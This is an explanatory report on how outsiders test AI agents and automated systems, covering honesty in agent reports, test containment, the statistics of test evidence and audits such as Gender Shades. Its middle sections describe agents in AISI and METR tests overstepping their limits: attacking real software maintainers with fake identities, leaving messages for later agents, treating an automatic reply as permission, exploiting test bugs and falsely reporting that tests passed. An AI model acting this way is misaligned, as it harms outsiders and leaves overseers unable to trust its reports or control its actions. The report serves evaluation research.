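The method is still unproven. Wang and colleagues invented their travel and industrial cases to illustrate it, and the software they released checks only some of the rules. They haven't shown that different testers would reach the same seven verdicts from the same log, and testers seem especially likely to disagree on the verdict about value.

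### Comparing a report with the agent's judgement

The agent told the patient that her hotel was booked, although it never received a confirmation. The report was unsupported and possibly wrong, but the agent may have mistaken the error page for a confirmation. In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) want testers to distinguish such a mistake from a dishonest report.

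They define an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgement at the time, in a situation that requires faithful reporting. In symbols, a report has an honesty bug if there is a statement *p* for which

*F*(*x*) = 1 and *S*(*j*ₚ, *p*) ≠ *S*(*y*, *p*)

*F*(*x*) is 1 if the situation *x* requires faithful reporting. The report is *y*, and *j*ₚ is the model's judgement about *p* when it makes the claim. *S* is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false".

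In their example, an agent has to run a set of software tests and report whether all of them passed. The log shows that one failed. The agent notes the failure in its reasoning just before reporting, but then reports that they all passed. For the statement "all tests passed", the agent's judgement is 0 (false) and its report is 1 (true), so this is an honesty bug. The log proves that the report is false, and the reasoning is the evidence that the agent had judged it false.

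Xiao and colleagues count the original reasoning text as direct evidence, but not a summary of it or an explanation the model gives later. Many outside testers can't see the original text, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as the answers to follow-up questions. The patient could ask the agent whether the hotel sent a confirmation. If the agent says no, it may have known this all along, or it may have changed its mind when she asked. Unless she can rule out the second explanation, the honesty verdict is "inconclusive", even though she knows the report was unsupported.

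Testers might reduce this problem by saving the conversation just before the report and asking the question in a copy. At that point the model hasn't committed to a claim, although the question could still make it reconsider. The copy may also lack the hidden reasoning from the original run.

Xiao and colleagues propose a way to test how well such questions work. Testers would use models whose reasoning is visible and have people read it to identify each model's judgement. The question-based method would have no access to that reasoning, and testers would count how often its results matched the readers' conclusions. Xiao and colleagues haven't done this yet, and they report no experiments of their own. Their definition and testing framework are also proposals, though they build on earlier studies that compared models' statements with the models' stated beliefs or with records of their actions.

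The visible reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. Xiao and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Cohere in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload something to an outside address while its reasoning described answering without any tools. Wang and colleagues neither require private reasoning nor treat it as authoritative. Their position works for the unauthorised payment, because the patient's instructions and the payment record are enough evidence, but not for a charge of dishonesty, which depends on what the model judged to be true.

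The patient may not need to prove that the agent was dishonest. If she arrives in Leeds and has no room, it makes little difference to her whether the agent misread the page or misrepresented it. She can count how many of the agent's claims the records contradict, which doesn't require access to its reasoning. She should also check for omissions, which the definition of an honesty bug excludes. The report "the train is booked" can be true even if it leaves out that the agent paid without permission.

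### Agents that went outside their task

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and solve a challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other models took none in their 44 runs.

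In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

AISI hadn't asked for any of this, but its test made the behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named some systems as out of scope, but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. These setup errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes went outside the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

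Nine runs in 43 is also a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this again, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. It left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A tester can prevent this in a simulator by resetting everything between runs, but can't do that when the agents use the live internet.

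AISI's next test was entirely simulated. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent was stuck on a hard cybersecurity task and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of the agent's actions, so none of them could reach a real person. The team ran each scenario five times and counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to a software project outside the task.

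According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out supply chain attacks against instructions in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios.

These percentages could be too low for the situations tested, because some agents ran out of time while still trying to create an account. But the percentages don't measure how often the models would do this in ordinary work, since the team designed the scenarios to bring the behaviour out. Souly and colleagues also think some of Astra's behaviour may have come from noticing that the environment was simulated.

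They then made a paired comparison in the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra outside its task. The original instructions listed what was in scope, and the new version added one line saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Someone who thinks an agent should be given explicit limits will worry mostly about the 4 runs, while someone who thinks it should never deceive strangers to finish a task will count all 26 as failures.

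In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs and always got the same automatic reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was automatic. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, a generic message doesn't give authority, so these runs fail. The automatic reply is also a very simple simulation of a user. A real user might have said no, so a tester should refuse permission in some runs and see whether the agent stops.

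An ordinary user couldn't repeat these tests. In both, AISI used models with their cyber classifiers turned off. OpenAI and Anthropic normally use these filters to block dangerous activity. AISI also had access to Astra before its public release and could read its full reasoning. The results are therefore evidence about the models without the filters, which would probably have blocked much of what Astra did.

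In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked the other way round. According to OpenAI's summary of its safety overview for Astra, the model was significantly less likely than Sol to take actions such as unauthorised transactions in browsing and office work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, adds that in another of OpenAI's tests Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both rankings may be right, because the tests covered different situations. Someone choosing an agent to book trips should give more weight to the browsing and office tests, but still run their own.

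### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even with a complete log, testers have to decide how to score an agent that reaches the goal by breaking the rules. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would take to do the task, not the time the agent runs.

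METR (2026) counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
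| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five working years.

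The usual method of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much work a model can do within the rules, though it may underestimate a model that took a shortcut but could have solved the task properly. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can achieve by any means, but only in an environment with the same bugs. Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by using seven verdicts that record the result and the broken rule separately. A tester who has to publish a single number should at least report how many attempts broke the rules and what the number would have been under the other scoring methods.

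She also can't compare cheating rates from different testers without checking how each defines cheating. AISI defines it as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). METR's definition includes exploiting bugs, even if no one prohibited it. METR also believes that the exact wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

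METR had access to the finished model, a "railfree" version of it and the raw reasoning, all of which can help a tester detect cheating. A tester with black-box access might see only a correct answer and count it as a success even if the agent cheated. To reduce this risk, she can keep the expected answers where the agent can't reach them and check the work as well as the result.

### Containing the agent

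The software project's maintainer never agreed to take part in AISI's exercise. The test made the maintainer a stakeholder, which the tester had a duty to prevent. AISI had left the internet on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, which would have put a barrier between the agents and outside systems. With the filters also off, he was not at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets.

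AISI accepts much of this criticism. It says it didn't reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

Telling an agent that it has no internet access is not enough either. Anthropic describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by a partner, in which its Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A tester therefore needs to check the barrier herself before starting the agent, for example by confirming that the test machine can't open an outside website.

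A closed simulation like the one for Astra protects outsiders much better, and it still revealed the behaviour AISI was looking for. It is less realistic, so the model may notice the difference, but that seems acceptable for tests that might harm strangers. AISI ran a later set of cybersecurity tests with the internet off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake still gave the models more access inside the simulated network than intended. Because the network was simulated, the mistake affected the result without exposing anyone outside.

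The heart patient has less control than AISI because her booking agent may run on the company's servers, where she can't turn off its internet access. But she can limit what she gives it. With a mock booking site, a new email account and a payment card that works only on that site, she could test for unauthorised purchases without risking her savings or booking a real hotel room. She should also leave out personal files. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite precautions. If her agent can still contact strangers through tools she doesn't control, she should watch the run and be ready to stop it.

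She also needs a plan for anything that gets past these limits. AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of the alert, then worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. For a test of a booking agent, the plan could be as simple as keeping a list of every business the agent contacts, so that she can cancel the bookings the same day.

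## From test results to a supported claim

After the runs, the tester has a set of traces, some of which show failures. Suppose that in one of the woman's simulator runs, the car kept an ambulance waiting at a red light for 25 seconds although the lane beside it was empty. Her rule allows 10 seconds. So far she has shown only that the car broke one rule in one run, though she may feel that this proves her point.

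Akintunde and colleagues look for "ethically significant" deviations, but they don't set out how much evidence a tester needs before she reports one to anyone else. It seems reasonable to ask for four things:

- *The failure recurs.* If the simulator gives the same result whenever it starts from the same random seed (the number that determines its chance events), she can replay the run to rule out a recording error. She should then try other seeds. If the car fails with only 2% of them, she needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another failure, so a handful of clean repeats doesn't refute the original.
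- *It exceeds the tolerance by more than the measurement error.* A delay of 11 seconds doesn't clearly break a 10-second limit if her timing could be off by 2 seconds.
- *It survives other explanations*, such as a bug in the simulator.
- *It can arise in use.* An ambulance driver could tell her whether the scene is realistic. The software and settings also have to match those on the road, unlike in AISI's runs with the cyber filters off.

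### Four claims and their evidence

"This car can block an ambulance without good reason" is the easiest claim to support, because one confirmed trace is enough, whether she found it by luck, from a tip-off or with an automated search.

She can't support the opposite claim, that the car never does this. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes "complete" sets of tests, which every correct program passes and every faulty program fails at least once. For a black box, this guarantee holds only under assumptions about how the system works inside, typically a maximum number of internal states. A company that builds a controller for driverless freight trains can check such assumptions against its source code, but an outsider can't.

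"The car blocks one ambulance in a hundred" is a claim about a rate, so the woman needs a sample of scenarios that resembles real traffic. To claim that the car blocks ambulances more often in poor districts than in rich ones, she needs two such samples or a set of matched pairs. Claims about rates and comparisons need far more test runs than most people expect.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the car passes every run. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simple rule for this situation, which came from the statistician Hanley. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

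*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%. If the car failed more often than that, 300 runs would include a failure at least 95% of the time. After 20 clean runs the bound is 14%, so the car could still be failing in one run out of eight. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the study, the risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%.

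The runs have to be independent. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that extra trials within one highly correlated session add little evidence. If the woman tests ten junctions 30 times each, and the car always behaves the same way at the same junction, her 300 runs count as only ten independent ones, and the bound for junctions in general is about 26%.

The oracle also has to detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that they found none. If the woman's oracle catches only half of the failures, 300 runs with no detected failures are still consistent with a failure rate of 2%.

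If the car does fail, she should report a confidence interval along with the failure rate. With 6 failures in 300 runs, the observed rate is 2%, and the 95% Wilson interval, which works well for rates near zero, is 0.9% to 4.3%.

Whether a clean record is good enough depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong. Say the city requires a failure rate below 1%, and the car passes 50 runs out of 50. If the city presumes that the car complies, the presumption stands. If it presumes that the car doesn't comply, the maker has to supply another 250 or so passing runs, because the upper bound on the failure rate after 50 is still about 6%.

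The presumption also affects how much a company will disclose. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that the law doesn't specify the presumption. If auditors presume that a tool is fair, its owner does best by releasing as little data as possible. They add that statistical significance applies only to rejecting a presumption, so no amount of data can confirm with statistical significance that a presumed-fair tool is fair.

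### Telling two rates apart

Suppose the woman suspects that the car blocks 10% of ambulances in rich districts and 15% in poor ones. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of runs she needs on each side:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the districts don't differ, she has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is her chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 683 runs in each kind of district. Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect. For 10% against 20%, the table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 201.

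With only 100 runs on each side, she would have about a 19% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 15%. If she found no difference, the maker couldn't claim that the districts get equal treatment, because she would probably have missed a difference of that size.

Matched pairs can reduce the number of runs. She could build 200 scenes and run each one twice, changing only the district's recorded income. Say the results are:

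| Result of the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Passes in both districts | 170 |
| Fails in both | 10 |
| Fails only in the poor district | 15 |
| Fails only in the rich district | 5 |

The failure rates are 12.5% and 7.5%. Only the 20 pairs with different results are evidence about the effect of income. If income made no difference, the failure in each of these pairs would be equally likely to occur in either district, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. Two separate random samples of 200 with the same failure rates would be weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. Pairing most reduces the number of tests needed when most scenes are either easy for the car in both districts or hard in both.

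She can also get by with fewer runs if she measures something finer than pass or fail, such as seconds of delay. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, describes a method that needs 80 trials to establish a difference from successes and failures, but only 18 to establish the same difference with a continuous score.

A tester can't simply check the result after every ten runs and stop when it becomes significant, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that allows repeated checks, so she can stop early when the difference is large and still control the risk of error. Without such a test, she should choose the number of runs before she starts and keep to it.

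### Getting a rate from searched scenarios

A guided search steers towards failures, so the percentage of scenarios that fail depends on how well it searches. If 30 of 200 scenarios fail, the car doesn't necessarily fail 15% of the time on the road.

To estimate a failure rate, the Stanford AI Lab recommends importance sampling. The tester chooses difficult scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. If *p*(*X*) is the probability of scenario *X* on the road and *q*(*X*) is its probability in the test, the estimate is

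failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*X*)/*q*(*X*) over all the runs that failed

Suppose 1% of the car's encounters with ambulances happen in fog. In 200 ordinary random runs, the woman would expect only two in fog, so she makes half of her runs foggy instead:

| | Fog | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters on the road, *p* | 1% | 99% |
| Share of test runs, *q* | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure, *p*/*q* | 0.02 | 1.98 |
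| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Failures | 20 | 1 |
| Weighted failures | 0.4 | 1.98 |

The uncorrected rate is 21 out of 200, or 10.5%. The weighted failures add up to 2.38, and dividing by 200 gives 1.19%.

The one failure in clear weather counts as much as 99 failures in fog, so it makes up most of the estimate. If that run had passed, the estimate would have been 0.2%. The woman has learned a lot about fog but needs many more clear runs before she can give a reliable overall rate. Importance sampling saves the most runs when nearly all failures come from the rare scenes that she tests heavily. She still can't leave out clear weather, because no weight can correct for scenarios she never runs.

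She also has to know both probabilities. If fog accounts for 5% of encounters instead of 1%, the same results give a failure rate of 1.95%, so she should report the estimate for several plausible fog percentages. A search that adjusts after every run usually has no *q* that she can write down. She can use the search to learn where the failures are, then fix *q*, draw a new set of scenarios from it, and calculate the rate from that set alone.

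### Ruling out other explanations

An error in the simulator might have caused the car's 25-second delay. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports such an error in a simulated test of robot software. Five of the 200 scenarios registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the software had done anything meaningful, so software that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The same five did this in every evaluation, with different versions of the software, which suggested that the scenarios were the cause.

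The woman can do something similar by replacing the car's software with a simple script that pulls into the empty lane. If the simulator still records a blocked ambulance, the scene or the scoring is probably wrong. The script also tests for physical causes, since a car that is already moving too fast, or is on ice, may be unable to make room whatever its software does. If the script makes room from the same position and speed, the car had enough time, space and grip. If it doesn't, she should start the run earlier to see whether the software's earlier driving caused the problem.

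Even a simulator without obvious bugs may differ from the road, so she should repeat some scenes on a closed track if she can, including some that the car passed. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a robot in the same tasks in simulation and in reality. At the easiest level, it succeeded in 10 of 15 simulated trials and 12 of 15 real ones. At the hardest level, it never succeeded in either. The results are broadly similar, but 15 trials are too few to tell whether the simulator is slightly too hard. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, researchers can use pairs of real and simulated trials to correct the simulated results. This saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the real and simulated results are closely related, and none when they are unrelated.

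To check for a sensing fault, she can make the ambulance easier to detect without changing what the car would have to do to make way. For example, she could send the radio message earlier, repeat it, or add a siren and flashing lights. If the car then makes way, it had probably failed to register the ambulance in time. The finding is still valid, but she should report that the car failed to respond, not that it gave the ambulance a low priority.

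Chance is a particular problem if she noticed the 25-second delay because it was the longest of 200. The longest delay is usually long partly by chance, so repeats will tend to be shorter. She should estimate the delay from new runs of the same scene and leave out the original run.

A silent update could also produce a false difference. Parashar and colleagues assume that the system's policy stays fixed during testing, but an outsider often can't ensure this. If she tests all the rich districts on Monday and all the poor ones on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like discrimination. Alternating between rich and poor districts largely prevents this. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that operators of robot fleets break down failures by hardware, calibration and software version, and she can do the same for software version if the car reports it.

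Finally, the oracle may not match what she wants. To check, she can mix the failed traces with passed ones, hide the verdicts and judge the traces again a week later. If she now accepts the 25-second delay, the rule needs changing. She then has to apply the new rule to all the traces, since it may fail some that passed before. She should also confirm it on fresh runs, because she adjusted it to fit the existing traces.

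### Testing many rules on the same data

Suppose the woman uses her runs to check 20 rules, on districts, hospitals, times of day and so on, and the car breaks none of them. At a significance level of 5%, she should expect one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Rules tested on the same runs are often related, so one unlucky batch of runs can cause several false alarms at once, which together may look like strong evidence.

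Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees, and that collecting fresh data for each audit doesn't solve the problem of running many tests. That problem gets worse when the number of tests isn't known in advance or depends on earlier results.

A simple correction is to divide the significance level by the number of rules. With 20 rules, each result has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. She then needs more runs to tell 10% from 15%, about 1,300 on each side instead of 683.

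The correction works only if she counts every rule she tried. If she tests 20 and reports only the one that failed, nobody else can tell how surprising the result is. She can prevent this by writing down the rules, tolerances and number of runs beforehand and leaving a dated copy with someone else. She can still follow up surprises. For example, she could use a third of her budget to explore, choose the two most worrying patterns, and test only those on new runs at 2.5% each.

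None of this applies to a confirmed trace of a car driving into an ambulance. The trace shows that the car can do this, no matter how many rules the tester was checking.

### Intention and responsibility

If the car really is slower to make way in poor districts, the woman may suspect that the maker intended this. Black-box tests can't show whether the maker did, because the same behavior could come from a deliberate rule, outdated maps of poor districts, or training on too few of their streets.

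She can rule out outdated maps and narrow streets as the explanation if the delay changes with the recorded income while the map and the street stay the same. But this shows only that the software responds to income, and training can produce such a response without anyone having asked for it. The best evidence of intention is usually in documents or admissions, as in the Volkswagen case.

When an AI agent makes a false report, a tester may also want to know what the agent judged to be true at the time. Xiao and colleagues say that anyone who develops a method for inferring this from outside should report how often the method raises false alarms, misses real conflicts and reaches no verdict. They also say a method that works on open models needs separate validation on proprietary ones.

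Responsibility often doesn't depend on intention. New York's law on hiring tools concerns disparate impact, a difference in outcomes between groups, which an auditor can measure without knowing why the tool favours one group. A maker can also be careless without intending harm.

Porter (not the author who led the *Trustworthy Autonomy* study) makes a broader argument in a philosophy thesis. Responsibility for what an autonomous system does traces back to the people who decided to delegate to it, even if they later had no control over its actions or knowledge of them. In Porter's view, these people deserve blame if their purpose in delegating didn't justify the risk they imposed on others, and today's systems don't meet the conditions for being morally responsible themselves.

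On this account, the woman has to show that the maker's cars impose a risk on patients and argue that the benefits of driverless taxis don't justify it, without having to show that the maker wanted her ambulance to wait. The maker can dispute both the risk and the claim that it's unjustified. But once it has received a report of a failure it can reproduce, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the failure.

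### What the report should contain

The maker can contest the finding properly only if it can repeat the test. The woman's report should therefore include:

- the product, software version, settings and dates, and the kind of access she had
- the stakeholder's rule with its values and tolerance, and when she fixed them
- how she chose the scenarios, and the starting conditions, random seeds and simulator version for each run
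- the number of runs, including passes and any she discarded, with her reasons for discarding them
- the rule for when to stop, and any help that people gave the system during a run
- the full traces and recordings
- the number of failures out of the total, with an interval
- the other explanations she checked, and those she couldn't check

*Physical AI* asks for several of these items in reports on robots, including the starting conditions, the assistance allowed and the stopping rule. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* is a good model for handling the data. Its researchers watched the recording of every claimed success instead of relying on the automatic score, gave their reason for excluding the five faulty scenarios, and released the results of every run. The woman should likewise watch the recording of every claimed failure.

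She should also simplify the failing scene, as Xiao and colleagues recommend for dishonest reports by AI agents. She can remove one vehicle or pedestrian at a time and keep the change if the car still blocks the ambulance. If only the car, the ambulance and an empty lane remain, the maker can reproduce the failure more easily and will find it harder to blame something else.

It helps if she states what evidence would change her conclusion. For example, if the maker's logs showed that the radio message never reached the car, she would withdraw any claim that the car ignored it but would still report that the ambulance had to wait. If the maker thinks 10 seconds is too strict, it can use her traces to recalculate the result with a limit of 15 seconds.

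The woman can publish the failures and her method for generating scenarios, but keep back a new set made with the same method, to stop the maker from repairing the car only for the published scenes. Xiao and colleagues similarly want researchers to check whether a repair works on unseen tasks and doesn't make the system worse at its job. If the updated car clears the published junction in 5 seconds but still takes 25 seconds at the ones she kept back, the maker hasn't fixed the underlying problem.

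## How outside testing compares with audits and red-teaming

Besides the woman's own testing, a regulator can require an audit of the car's maker, and the maker can hire a red team, a group of testers who try to make a system misbehave. Auditors and red teams may both give the car difficult scenes and watch what it does, as she would, and people often use the names loosely. But each kind of test is meant to answer a different question, so the same car can do well in one and badly in another.

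Cen and Alur define an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed beforehand. The auditor may test the system, but may also read documents, check records and interview staff. For example, an auditor could find out whether the maker investigates every complaint from an ambulance crew, which nobody could learn by testing the car.

Auditors differ in how independent they are. In Cen and Alur's terms, internal auditors work for the organisation they audit, external auditors are independent firms that the organisation hires, and third-party auditors are people it didn't hire, such as regulators and journalists. Laws don't always use "third party" this way. Illinois will soon require third-party audits of large AI developers, but each developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

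Red-teaming is an adversarial search for harmful behaviour, and the developer usually commissions it. A red team might try to stop the robotaxi with false radio messages or a sticker on a road sign. A trick that works counts as a finding, even if the car makes way for every real ambulance.

Stakeholder-led testing, which the King's group proposed, starts from the concerns of the people a system affects. In typical cases, the three compare like this:

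| | Audit | Red-teaming | Stakeholder-led testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | A law, a standard or the client | Usually the developer | People the system affects |
| Access | Anything from queries to code, documents and interviews | Often a version from before release, sometimes without its filters | Usually black-box |
| How testers choose cases | To cover the criteria | To find failures, by skill or automated search | To match a stakeholder's concerns |
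| What the result supports | A judgement on whether the system or company meets the criteria | A claim that a failure is possible | A claim that the system breaks a stakeholder's rule |
| Who sees it | The client, sometimes a regulator, and often the public in part | The developer, who may publish a summary | Anyone the stakeholder tells |
| What follows | A certificate, a penalty or a list of changes | Repairs, often before release | Publicity, a complaint or negotiation, but nobody has to act |

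Real projects often mix these. One of the best-known outside audits began with a problem that a researcher had met herself.

### Gender Shades

Several companies sell software that labels a photograph of a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, in April and May 2017. Buolamwini, who is Black, has said that face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask.

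None of the companies had commissioned the audit. Their documentation didn't describe the training data or report accuracy on the usual test sets. The researchers used the public interfaces, as any programmer could.

They first checked two existing sets of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in the first and 86.2% in the second had lighter skin. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of the first set, a US government benchmark of 500 people. A product could misclassify all 22 and still score over 95%.

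Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments had many women and their populations were towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker, so a small misjudgement would rarely put someone in the wrong group. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

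These are the shares of people whom each product misclassified:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures fit together only if the rate is the share of each group that the product got wrong.)

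IBM's product misclassified about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and one of 385 lighter-skinned men. The 95% intervals for the error rates are roughly 29% to 41% for the women and 0% to 1.5% for the men, so chance can't explain the gap. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the photographs, but every product made most of its errors on them.

Looking at gender and skin tone together was important. IBM's product had an error rate of 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for everyone with darker skin, but it failed for more than a third of darker-skinned women.

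### What the audit could and couldn't establish

Differences between the countries' photographs could have produced the result, since the European ones tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and skin types varied most. Of its 437 members of parliament, 346 had darker skin and 91 had lighter skin. Microsoft's product classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, so the differences between countries can't fully explain the result.

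The audit couldn't establish why the products failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour might not be the whole cause, because darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. A tester could run a paired comparison by darkening or lightening only the skin in a photograph. But she would need the company's records to find out what was in the training data. Casper and colleagues say a main advantage of access to such records is that an auditor can trace a problem to a dataset or to one of the developers' decisions.

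More access to the outputs would also have helped. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, while IBM added a confidence score. Without scores for both labels, outside testers couldn't tell how the error rates would change if a company moved its cutoff between "male" and "female".

The error rates also don't apply directly to other photographs. Official portraits have good lighting and a cooperative subject, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures. The rates don't measure how many people the products misclassified in practice, because that depends on who used them and for what.

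### What the companies changed

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed. They published the names in February 2018. Security researchers similarly warn a company about a flaw and give it time to respond before they tell the public. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days.

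Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the products again in August 2018 with the same photographs. They added products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. The table gives the gap between each product's error rates for its worst and best groups, in percentage points:

| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
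| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three companies from the first audit made this improvement without worsening results for everyone else. Their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, mostly because their products made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. The updated products did much better on the same photographs, which weakens the argument that the photographs caused the original errors.

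IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it contributed to the change. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for those two and couldn't tell whether they had been improving more slowly or had started from a worse position.

The products may also have improved more on these photographs than on others. The researchers hadn't given the set to the companies, but the paper contained enough information for someone to rebuild it. Testing the products on new faces could have shown whether this had happened, just as the heart patient's unpublished scenes could be used to test a repair to the car.

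IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini reported 16.97%. IBM counted only the photographs on which its product was at least 99% confident, but Raji and Buolamwini counted every label. A customer whose software accepts every label should expect something closer to the higher figure.

Better gender labels also didn't fix face recognition in general. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 algorithms, most of them from companies, could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

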